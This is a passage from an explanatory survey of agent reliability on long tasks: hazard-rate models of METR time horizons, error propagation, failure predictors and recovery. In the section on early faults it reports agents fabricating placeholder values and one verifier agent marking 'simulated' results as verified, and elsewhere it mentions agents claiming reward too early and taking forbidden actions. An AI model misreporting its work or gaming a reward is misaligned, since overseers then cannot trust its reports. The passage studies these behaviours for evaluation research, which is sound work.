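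Shared errors also limit how far voting can reduce the error rate. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that takes up to 13 votes on each step, and reports that 3.4 steps in a million go wrong. It also reports a correlation of 0.42 between the errors of different votes, which fell to 0.18 with more random variation in the answers and to about 0.08 with models from different companies. With a correlation of 0.08 and a 5% error rate for single votes, the paper's formula for correlated votes allows about 0.4% of steps to go wrong. Over 100 independent steps, that would mean a 33% chance of at least one error, against 0.03% at the reported rate. The reported rate is hard to reconcile with the correlation, and it comes from the company that sells the system, so it is weak evidence that voting can make errors this rare.

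Checking each result instead of voting on it has a similar limit. Liu and colleagues analyse a system that checks every result and retries the step if the check rejects it. In their hypothetical example, the check rejects half of all attempts, 0.02% of the results it accepts are wrong, and the system makes up to 12 attempts per step. Their bound then guarantees that at least 95.6% of 100-step trajectories are correct throughout. Unlimited attempts would raise this only to 98.0%, because retrying does not fix wrong results that the check accepts.

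### Errors and harm in trajectories that pass

MAKER succeeds only if every accepted move is right, but an agent can make errors and still pass the two 2026 tests. In *APIFlow-Bench*, for example, it can send the expired token again, read the error message, get a new token and pass. The share of trajectories without an error could therefore be far lower than the 74.4% pass rate. Agents completed tasks more often than the product of their solo pass rates predicts, but the formula might still be accurate for the chance of at least one error.

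Pass rates are even less informative about forbidden actions. Both tests grade whether the agent produced the required result, so an agent that exposed a customer's password along the way could still pass. Even if the graders looked for such actions, the tests would be too small to find rare ones. The 855 trajectories on Postman's nine worlds contain roughly 12,000 tool calls, so if an agent took a forbidden action once in 100,000 calls, the testers would most likely see none. At the same rate, the five million steps of the deployment described in the first section would include about 50 forbidden actions.

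## Is the failure rate constant over the length of a task?

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, but their success rate falls more slowly than it would if the failure rate were constant. This doesn't show that an agent becomes more reliable as it works through a single task. The best-known data come from METR, which measures a task's length by the time a person needs to complete it, and each of its tasks has only one length. In this section, a failure is a task the agent does not complete, unless otherwise stated.

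### Survival curves and half-lives

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, such as a patient's death or a machine's breakdown. The survival curve S(t) gives the share of cases in which the event has not happened by time t. The hazard means the same as before, except that it is a rate per minute instead of a chance per step.

If the hazard is constant, the survival curve falls exponentially and has a half-life, as in radioactive decay. With a half-life of 60 minutes, 50% of cases survive one hour, 25% survive two and 12.5% survive three. A case that has lasted an hour has the same chance of surviving the next hour as a new case. The independence formula gives the same curve, measured in steps instead of time. An agent whose steps are each 99% reliable has a half-life of about 69 steps.

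### A constant rate per minute of human work

METR gives agents a set of mostly software tasks, estimates how long people need for each, and fits a curve of the success rate against that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a single number describes the whole curve: a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need. An agent's 50% horizon would then be its half-life.

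Ord drew exponential curves, which have one adjustable parameter, through METR's results for six agents and found that they fitted roughly as well as METR's own two-parameter curves. He also compared the task lengths at which an agent succeeds 80% and 50% of the time, which should have a ratio of ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, if the hazard is constant. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, and Ord considered the difference from 0.32 to be within the margin of error. He made no formal statistical comparison and said that someone should.

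The mechanism he suggested is a chain of subtasks that must all succeed, so doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

People did not follow this pattern. In METR's data, they completed about half of the tasks that take 1.5 hours. A constant hazard would therefore predict about 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that the curve pools people of different ability, and that the success rate of such a pool declines more slowly than an exponential even if each person has a constant hazard.

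Cutting the hazard by some factor at all times lengthens every time horizon by the same factor if the hazard is constant, but not in general. For the falling hazard that Ord later came to favour, halving the hazard makes every horizon about 3.2 times as long. The web version of the essay, Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), adds the incorrect claim that the two factors are equal whatever the survival curve.

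### A hazard that falls

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis that lets the hazard change over time:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

The scale λ is the task length at which the success rate has fallen to 37%. If the shape κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's exponential. The hazard rises if κ is above 1, as it does for a car part that wears out, and falls if κ is below 1.

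Hamilton's estimate of κ was below 1 for every model, at about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models, compared with 0.37 for people. He found no link between a model's size and its κ, so better models had a lower hazard overall but not one that fell more quickly. He interpreted this to mean that a person who understands a task well enough to survive the first few minutes rarely fails later, whereas models keep a higher background rate of failure throughout. He cautioned that the data were limited, especially for older models that fail almost every task.

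This persuaded Ord to abandon the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He noted that a more flexible curve always fits at least as well, but κ was significantly below 1 for every model. Claude Opus 4.5 puzzled him because its very long 50% horizon and ordinary 80% horizon suggest an unusually low κ, yet its estimated κ was similar to that of other models. He suspected that noise explained the mismatch.

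Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with the one METR uses, S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. Each curve fitted seven models better than the other did, and an overall score slightly favoured METR's. METR (2026) repeated the comparison in March on newer models, up to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. It removed one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and predicted the results on the missing family. The Weibull curve and most versions of METR's curve did about equally well. The version of METR's curve with the same β for every model did best, which suggests that the data are too limited to estimate a separate slope for each model.

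### The middle of the data cannot settle the tails

The table below compares three curves that all have a 50% horizon of 60 minutes. In this table, METR's curve has β = 1, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, about the same ratio as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Human time of the task | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 80% |
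| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| Longest task with 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 36 seconds |

For tasks between 15 minutes and four hours long, the Weibull curve and METR's curve are never more than six percentage points apart, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of about 12. Ord estimated a factor of 20 for the curves fitted to real data. The 99% horizon is also very sensitive to the Weibull parameter κ. As κ increases from 0.6 to 0.9, the range Hamilton gives for leading models, the success rate on a two-hour task falls only from 35% to 27%, but the 99% horizon rises from 3 seconds to 33 seconds.

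Tests on very easy tasks could distinguish the curves. On tasks that take a person 36 seconds, METR's curve in the table predicts that the agent fails 1% of the time, and the Weibull curve predicts 4%. But METR's suite has only about 230 tasks, which range from one second to more than 20 hours. If 30 of them took about 36 seconds, the agent would be expected to fail 0.3 tasks under METR's curve and 1.3 under the Weibull curve. Hamilton estimated that telling the curves apart at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, preferably independent ones.

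METR usually has an agent attempt each task about eight times, but the repeated attempts add less information than their number suggests. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in 83% of the sets of repeated attempts, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. If attempts were independent and success depended only on the agent and the task's length, this would have happened in about 60% of the sets.

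Results on very short or very long tasks can also distort the estimated 50% horizon. METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. Although this could only improve the model's record, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. METR's curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few such failures flatten the curve, which moves the 50% point.

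### Two ways to get a falling hazard

On the Weibull curve in the table, the hazard falls from about 3.6% per minute at one minute to about 0.7% at one hour and 0.4% at four hours. METR's curve also has a falling hazard when β is 1 or less, so the near tie between the two curves is not evidence against a decline.

One possible cause is that each agent becomes less likely to fail as it proceeds. An agent that has found the right files and got the tests working has fewer ways to go wrong. Hamilton explains the low κ for people in roughly this way.

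The other is selection, in which the trajectories most likely to fail tend to fail early, leaving those less likely to fail. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 trajectories. In 500 of them the hazard stays at 5% per step, perhaps because the instructions are ambiguous, and in the other 500 it stays at 0.5%.

| Steps completed | Survivors, 5% group | Survivors, 0.5% group | Average hazard at the next step |
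|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 2.75% |
| 50 | 38 | 389 | 0.90% |
| 100 | 3 | 303 | 0.54% |

The average hazard falls by a factor of five although no individual trajectory's hazard has fallen. A later section fits formal models of such mixtures.

METR doesn't record when in a trajectory an agent fails, so its data don't show which runs survive to a given point. Instead, METR compares success rates across tasks that take people different amounts of time. METR (2026) stresses that a time horizon measures an amount of human labour, not how long an AI can work independently. A "hazard" taken from the curve is therefore a difference between tasks, such as how much lower the success rate is on tasks that take people 61 minutes than on tasks that take them 60.

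An effect similar to selection can arise in this comparison. If some tasks are harder than others per minute of human time, the average success rate across tasks is an average of exponential curves with different half-lives, which declines more slowly than a single exponential would. Ord had already mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, adding that the hazard could still be constant for every task.

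Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that whenever β is 1 or less, METR's curve can arise from tasks that each have a constant hazard. The same curve can also arise from tasks whose hazards all rise as the agent proceeds, if the tasks differ enough in difficulty, so the curve reveals little about single tasks. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant but unequal hazards and fitted a Weibull curve to the results, the fitted κ was 0.53. That is below the range Hamilton found for leading models, so his estimates could come entirely from differences between tasks.

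*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) unintentionally provides another example. From an average per-step reliability of 61%, it projects success rates of 42% for 8 steps, 30% for 30 and 24% for 100. But a constant reliability of 61% would give a success rate of only 2% after 8 steps. The projections would make sense if Mittal had averaged separate curves for different models and tasks. They imply a failure rate of about 10% per step over the first 8 steps and 0.3% per step between steps 30 and 100, even though each curve in such an average would have a constant failure rate.

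Difficulty for AI systems may also not rise steadily with the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of METR's tasks is for AI systems and found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steeply. With a constant hazard and a half-life of 15 minutes, success would fall from 91% on 2-minute tasks to 25% on 30-minute tasks. But the agents did nearly as well on the 30-minute tasks, most likely because those tasks are barely harder for them.

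Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. METR found that 80% of single timed attempts were within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Researchers estimated the length of other tasks, and 80% of their estimates were within a factor of four. A task listed at eight hours may take only three, which makes agents look better on long tasks than they are. When METR tried to remove this noise, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 36% and its 80% horizon rose by 9%, so the curve became steeper. METR considers the size of the correction very uncertain.

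### What repeated attempts add

Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate differences between tasks from changes within them. Two attempts at a task expose the agent to twice the accumulated hazard of one. If the hazard within a task is constant, the chance that two attempts at a 60-minute task both succeed should equal the chance that one attempt at a 120-minute task succeeds. If the hazard rises as the agent proceeds, the matching single task is shorter than 120 minutes, and if the hazard falls, it is longer. Zhao proves that this holds even when tasks differ in difficulty, provided the mix of difficulties is the same at every length.

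He applied the test to METR's data. A multiple of 2 in the table below corresponds to a constant hazard.

| Model | 50% horizon | Multiple of the length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 100 minutes | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 241 minutes | 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 465 minutes | 1.5 | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 664 minutes | 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.9 |

In Zhao's main analyses, no model had an interval entirely above 2, so there is no sign that the hazard falls within tasks. For nine of the ten strongest models in METR's latest release, the interval was entirely below 2, which points to a rising hazard. Zhao's estimates imply that at the task length where GPT-5 succeeds half the time, two attempts at the same task both succeed about 44% of the time. Constant hazards would give about 37%, and if all tasks of that length were equally hard, the figure would be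 25%.

The evidence that the hazard rises is much weaker than the evidence that the old conclusion doesn't follow. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten intervals excluded a constant hazard. Anything else that makes the outcomes of attempts at the same task agree, such as a fault in the test software that affects all of them, has the same effect on the estimate as a rising hazard. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao says AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code, but the central argument is short enough to check by hand.

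Even a multiple reliably below 2 would have two possible explanations. The hazard might rise during a task, for instance because errors accumulate, or difficulty might grow faster than human completion time from one task to the next. To distinguish between them, a tester would have to cut the same task to several lengths and have the agent attempt each version many times. Postman's chains of subtasks are closer to this design than METR's tasks are, but their selective grading makes the success rates hard to interpret.

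### Counting failures by step

A more direct approach is to record the step at which each trajectory first goes wrong. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, applies the chain rule to these records. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses it on trajectories of up to 20 steps, along with a regression that gives every step its own baseline hazard. The event in that paper is an agent claiming its reward too early, but the method would work just as well for task failures or forbidden actions.

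Mittal varied the number of steps while keeping the kind of task the same, which isn't possible with METR's data. Nine models worked on four kinds of artificial task, such as tracking account balances, in 10,664 trajectories. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, a constant failure rate fitted the success rates better than a straight line or a sudden drop. But on the one task where agents had to choose their own tool calls, several models' success rates fell much faster than a constant failure rate predicts. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with 8 steps but 13% with 16, compared with a prediction of about 75%. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 67% to zero, compared with a prediction of 45%. Each rate appears to come from only about 15 trials, and the models were small or old by 2026 standards.

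Mittal also found that single-step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of trajectories to 44% in the last, and reports this as a rising hazard. But this accuracy is pooled over all steps, including those after a first error, so it can fall even if the hazard is constant. For example, if an agent has a constant hazard of 2% and gets every step wrong after its first error, its accuracy drops from 98% at step 1 to 52% at step 32. Mittal found that agents rarely recovered from a first error, so a constant hazard could explain much of the decline.

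In real coding work, failures seem to start early. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026; a different Zhao) examined 1,794 trajectories, averaging about 35 steps, in which agents worked at a command line. In the 1,184 that failed, human annotators marked the decisive error, the one that led to the failure. Half of these errors had occurred by step 7, although outward signs of trouble typically appeared only around step 16. So about 592 of the 1,794 trajectories had a decisive error in the first seven steps, a hazard of 5.6% per step. The other 592 errors occurred among the remaining 1,202 trajectories. If all of those had the average length, the hazard after step 7 was about 2.4% per step.

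This is the clearest sign of a falling hazard within trajectories, but selection would produce the same pattern. The study used 89 tasks, seven models and three kinds of agent software, and the weakest combinations probably failed first. Wang and colleagues describe a related problem in data on predicting failures. Nearly all the comparisons behind the reported accuracy are between trajectories on different tasks. For attempts at the *same* task, predictions made early in a trajectory about which attempt will fail are little better than chance.

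*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) replaces the annotators' judgement with an experiment. It restarts the agent from many points within a trajectory and measures how often it still succeeds from each one. The decisive step is where this success rate drops most. In 47 trajectories, it came at a median of 28% of the way through, and in four of them it came within the first five steps. A constant hazard can also produce early failures like these when failure is likely, because few trajectories last long enough to fail late. If an agent fails a kind of task nearly nine times in ten, a constant hazard puts the median failure at about 28% of the way through. The position of the decisive step therefore can't show whether the hazard falls unless the success rate on the same tasks is also known.

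## How does an early mistake change the steps that follow?

An early mistake can make the result of a later step wrong, even if the agent carries out that step correctly, because the step starts from a wrong value. It can also make the agent more likely to make new mistakes. In an experiment with a simple adding task, wrong answers in a model's history caused new mistakes, at least in models that answer without reasoning first. The evidence for real agents is weaker, because a hard task can produce many errors in one trajectory without any of them causing another.

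### How an error reaches later steps

A mistake can persist in the context (the text the model reads before each step), in a memory file that the harness later retrieves notes from, or in the environment (the files, databases and accounts that the agent changes). If an agent misreads a deadline of 5 March as 3 May, the wrong date may end up in an earlier message, a saved summary and a calendar entry. Correcting only one of them leaves the wrong date in the other two, where the agent may read it again.

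*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of where agents fail on long tasks, uses the term "history error accumulation" for early mistakes that carry into later steps. Its examples include a database query with a missing filter and a plan based on a wrong diagnosis. The agent treats the resulting table or plan as correct in later steps, so the final report can be consistent and still be wrong. Agents often respond to the symptoms with small local edits without rechecking the underlying assumption, which lets the error spread further.

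How soon an error does damage depends on when a later step needs the affected information. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate ordinary computer applications, measures this with a "latent horizon", the number of links between the error and the first later step that uses anything the error has affected, counted along the chain of steps that build on one another. In the invoice log from the first section, the agent opened the wrong order at step 4 and compared the invoice with it at step 5, so the horizon is one. Some errors come to light only in a final check, and others never do. The benchmark's designers aimed for 20% of tasks to have mostly a horizon of one, 35% two or three, and 30% four or more, with the other 15% containing errors that only the final check can catch. They chose these shares for balance, so they don't show how common each kind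 is in practice.

### Wrong answers planted in the history

The clearest evidence that mistakes cause further mistakes comes from an experiment in which researchers deliberately introduced mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each step, which they call a turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any mistake is in carrying out the instructions.

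A step counted as correct if the model updated its own previous total correctly. Suppose "river" stands for 12 and "stone" for −5. If a model wrongly reports 21 after "river" and then 16 after "stone", the second step counts as correct because 21 − 5 = 16. An error therefore lowers the score only at the step where the model makes it.

Sinha and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on single steps fell as the task went on. Either the growing length of the text or the growing number of mistakes in it could have caused this. To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at step 100. Accuracy was lower than at the first step even when none of the earlier answers were wrong, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Because the researchers chose the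 errors, a difficult stretch of the task can't have caused both the errors and the lower accuracy.

Larger models handled long tasks better. Those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at step 100 if every earlier answer was right, but their accuracy also dropped as the share of wrong earlier answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since the most likely continuation of a list full of wrong sums may be another wrong sum.

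Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning never referred back to those answers. Removing older steps from the context also helped models that answer directly, but this works only because the latest total contains everything the next step needs. An agent that needs an instruction from step 2 at step 90 can't discard its history so easily. Asking models to recheck their total at each step helped the Gemma 3 models early on, but the checks filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

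The experiment is weaker evidence about a single mistake, because Sinha and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers over the whole history, and one early mistake is only about 1% of that history at step 100. Self-conditioning also can't explain a trajectory's first mistake, since no mistakes come before it. Fewer than half of the trajectories of Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models, were free of errors after 15 steps, which implies an average hazard of at least 4.5% per step before self-conditioning could have any effect.

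For more realistic tasks, they read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and looked for cases where the agent repeated an earlier mistake until it failed. They found this in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation). They note that judging single steps on these benchmarks is subjective. An agent may also repeat a mistake simply because the task is still too hard for it.

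*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested which part of a step is fragile, using a similar task and the same family of Qwen3 models. Inserting blocks of irrelevant text hurt a counter that the model writes down and reads back at every step far more than it hurt the work the model does from scratch at each step. This suggests that the values an agent carries forward most need checking.

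*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) argues against pessimism about compounding errors. It tests a system on MD5, an algorithm that turns a file into a short fingerprint through a long series of exact calculations, each of which depends on earlier ones. The transcript has 196 steps, and the system made its arithmetic reliable by comparing several answers to the same small calculation, much as MAKER did with its votes. This can make a first error unlikely over a long chain, but a trajectory without errors doesn't show how an error would have affected later steps.

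### One unusual tool call and the next

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, looked for a similar effect in agents that use real software. The data come from 22 models that each attempted 108 tasks three times in Toolathlon, a benchmark that uses applications such as calendars, online shops and spreadsheets. Lee focused on the 515 model-task pairs in which some attempts succeeded and others failed. Within each pair, neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty can explain the difference in outcomes.

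For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful trajectories had used, leaving out trajectories by related models. A call to any other tool counted as off-path. The baseline rate of off-path calls was 18.1%. After an off-path call, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off-path too, measured over 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls.

The calculation compares each call with its own trajectory's average, so a trajectory that uses unusual tools throughout doesn't create the link by itself. This adjustment probably makes the link look slightly too weak, because with about 24 pairs per trajectory, independent calls would show a link of about −4 points.

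A bigger problem is that an off-path call may not be an error. The agent may have found another good route. If it reads five files in a row with an unlisted tool, it makes four consecutive pairs of off-path calls without making a mistake. Agents also retried the same failed tool after about 47% of tool errors. Holding the model and the task fixed doesn't remove this clustering, because neighbouring calls usually serve the same part of the task.

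Even if the link is entirely causal, it is too weak to explain a runaway decline. If each call influences only the next, the effect shrinks from 22.7 points on the next call to about 5 on the second and 1 on the third. A hundred off-path calls would then lead to about 29 further ones. The link was nearly as strong in trajectories that succeeded (20.7 points) as in those that failed (24.7 points). A longer-lasting effect is possible, because the whole history stays in the context, but Lee didn't measure one.

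Lee also compared the tools used in each trajectory with the list for its task. Successful attempts matched the list slightly better, by 0.060 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lee found no reliable difference 10%, 25% or 50% of the way through a trajectory, and only a small one at 75%, and interprets this as gradual drift. But the score also falls if an agent leaves out a listed tool, so an agent that gets stuck or stops too early will score badly at the end because it failed.

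Lee acknowledges that the data are observational. As a better test, Lee proposes copying a trajectory partway through, letting one copy continue and steering the other back towards the usual tools. Lee estimates that restarting the third of trajectories that strayed most would raise their success rate from 45% to 54%, but without such a test this is a calculation rather than an observed result.

### Early faults and unused evidence

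Wang and colleagues traced errors through 95 failed trajectories in which several agents worked together on a task, usually answering a question using web searches and code. For each trajectory, an annotator identified the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure. In the 88 trajectories from the larger of the two collections, this fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through. The median gap between the fault and its symptom was 5.5 steps, or 67% of the trajectory's length.

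About 42% of the faults were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 26% were fabrications. In some fabrications, an agent passed a placeholder such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" to a tool as if it were a real value, and the tool reported success. Misread observations were less common, but their symptoms tended to appear later, after a median of 8.5 steps compared with 5 for fabrications.

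In 68 of the 95 trajectories (72%), an observation or message contradicted the error before the symptom appeared. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on it. Usually an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it, though in 19 trajectories an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify the results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents that did change their plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the same problem recurred in another form.

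The delay before the symptom is long partly because of how Wang and colleagues define its start and end. They count from the earliest relevant fault they find to the step where an agent gives the wrong output as final, or where the trajectory ends. In 37 of the 88 trajectories, their starting point was earlier than the step that human annotators had marked as decisive, by a median of three steps. It was the same step in 40 and later in 11.

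The study covers only failed trajectories, so it can't show how often agents ignore evidence in general. Suppose 1,000 trajectories contain an early error and evidence against it. The agent uses the evidence in 900 of them, and ten of these fail. It ignores the evidence in the other 100, and 75 of these fail. Agents would have ignored the evidence in 75 of the 85 failures, or 88%, but in only 10% of all trajectories.

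The annotator was a language model, Claude, and the study includes no human check of its work beyond a comparison with existing labels. Claude read each complete trajectory before recording anything and knew that the trajectory had failed, so evidence that looked decisive to it may have been much less clear to an agent in the middle of the task. The trajectories were also not a random sample, so the figures are better for describing how failures unfold than for estimating how often an early error leads to failure.

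### Hard tasks can look like spreading errors

Wang and colleagues cite a result for the coding agent SWE-agent using GPT-4. Its attempts to edit a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. This could mean that one failure leads to another, but a similar gap can arise without any causal link. Suppose 80 of 100 edits are easy and succeed at once, while the other 20 are hard, always fail at first, and eventually succeed half the time. Then 90% of all edits eventually succeed, but only 50% of those with a failed first attempt do, because those edits were harder to begin with and not because the failure did any damage.

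The same confound affects whole trajectories. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) examines software that reads the beginning of a trajectory and predicts whether the agent will fail. Researchers usually score these predictors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed trajectory receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Published predictors often reach 0.85 to 0.94.

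In one example, the same agent attempted two coding tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt the failure rate of its task, without using the trajectory, reaches an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts. But it can't distinguish successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. In large collections, more than 99.9% of the comparisons used to compute a score are between different tasks or different models, so the score mostly measures how well a predictor recognises difficulty.

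The results below come from about 80,000 SWE-agent trajectories by three Llama 3 models.

| What the predictor knows | AUROC over all trajectories | AUROC within the same model and task |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 steps | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 steps | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 steps | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 steps | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Only how often the model fails this task | 0.95 | 0.50 |

In another collection, which has 67,074 trajectories from a Qwen3 coding model, the score within a task stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 even after 20 steps. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate that stopping unpromising attempts early would be worthwhile only at a score of roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

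If obvious early mistakes usually decided the outcome, the first few steps should separate good attempts from bad ones much better than they do. Lee's tool lists support the same conclusion, since they showed no reliable difference in the first half of a trajectory. In a 33-step trajectory, the early fault that Wang and colleagues describe would come around step 6, when these predictors are still little better than chance.

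This doesn't prove that early mistakes are harmless. Most of the predictors relied on surface features such as message lengths, error messages, repetition and word counts, which a wrong belief may not affect. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations, and these did little better early on. But if every attempt at a task starts with the same mistake, no predictor can use it to tell the attempts apart. An early mistake may also matter only if the agent fails to notice it later, in which case the early steps can't show whether the attempt will fail.

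### Why the damage can grow with the square of the length

Research on imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert from recordings, provides a worst case for how far errors can spread. A program that learns to drive from recordings of a good driver mostly sees a car in the middle of the lane. If it drifts towards the edge of the road, it may make many more errors because the recordings hardly cover that situation. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that if a program has an average error rate of ε in the expert's situations, and the penalty for each step is at most 1, its total penalty over T steps can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε.

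Until its first error, the program has made only the expert's choices, so it has encountered only the kinds of situations to which the per-step error rate ε applies. The chance of at least one error in T steps is therefore at most Tε. A trajectory with an error can contain at most T bad steps, so the expected number of bad steps is at most T × Tε, or T²ε.

The timing of the first error thus depends only on the error rate in clean states, those with no earlier error. The table assumes this rate is 0.1% at every step and compares a program whose errors don't affect later steps with one that gets every step wrong after its first error.

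| Steps | Chance of any error, both programs | Expected errors, no spreading | Expected errors, every later step wrong | Bound T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the expected number of errors by ten if errors don't spread to later steps, and by about 90 if they do. For a given number of steps, the chance of at least one error is the same whether or not errors spread. If an agent issues 100 refunds in one trajectory, the spread of errors greatly increases the expected number of wrong refunds but doesn't change the chance that all 100 are right.

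*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) showed when this quadratic growth can be avoided. In its method, the expert labels the situations that the learning program itself reaches, including those that follow its mistakes. If one mistake adds at most u to the total cost once the expert takes over, the extra cost is of order uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the program reaches. With an error rate of 0.1%, 100 steps and u = 3, uTε is 0.3, compared with 10 under quadratic growth. The value of u depends on how easily a mistake can be corrected, which the next section covers.

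Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that quadratic growth isn't inevitable even without such extra labels. Part of the reason is how the error is measured. If δ is the chance that a program departs from the expert anywhere in a trajectory, the extra cost is at most δT, which for a given δ grows only linearly with length. The bound becomes quadratic when δ is unknown and is replaced by its upper limit, Tε. This gives testers a reason to directly measure the share of complete trajectories that contain an error whenever that is feasible.

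For an AI agent, ε corresponds to the isolated step rate, if the tester starts the agent from states like those it meets while its work is still correct. This rate can predict the first error of any kind, but it doesn't account for forbidden actions that become likely only after an error. In full trajectories, the hazard of such an action can rise with each step, as more trajectories contain a wrong belief that the agent hasn't corrected.

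## How much does recovery lower the chance of failure?

Recovery greatly lowers the chance of failure if an agent usually repairs its errors before they do lasting damage. In this section's worked example, recovery raises the success rate from 40% to 80%. The agents that researchers tested in 2026 mostly recovered less well than the example assumes, and no repair can undo an act such as charging a customer twice. Until the last part of this section, "failure" means that the agent does not complete its task.

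### What counts as a recovery

Some measures of recovery cover only a single operation. For example, Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 figure of 57.2% for SWE-agent's success rate after a failed edit. The agent counts as having recovered once a later edit is applied, even if the new code is wrong and the task fails.

*When to Intervene?* (2026) also counts recovery error by error, but compares it with the outcome of the task. Across 727 trajectories with errors, agents completed the task in 60.0% of those where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none. So some errors are harmless, and an agent can repair all its errors and still fail. The gap between 60% and 20% probably overstates the benefit of recovery, because errors on easy tasks are likely to be easier to repair. Results of this kind also depend on how much evidence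 a repair needs before it is counted. *ReTerm* (2026), which trains agents to recover at a command line, accepts a repair only if later evidence confirms it, not on the agent's claim alone.

The strictest test of recovery is whether the agent still solves the task. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, applied this test to 2,518 trajectories in software engineering, command-line work and science. Annotators marked each trajectory's first mistake, defined as a decision that was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time and that led away from a solution. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of trajectories and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. Software engineering agents often recovered without recognising what had gone wrong, because test results and error messages steered them back. Command-line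 agents more often noticed the error but remained stuck.

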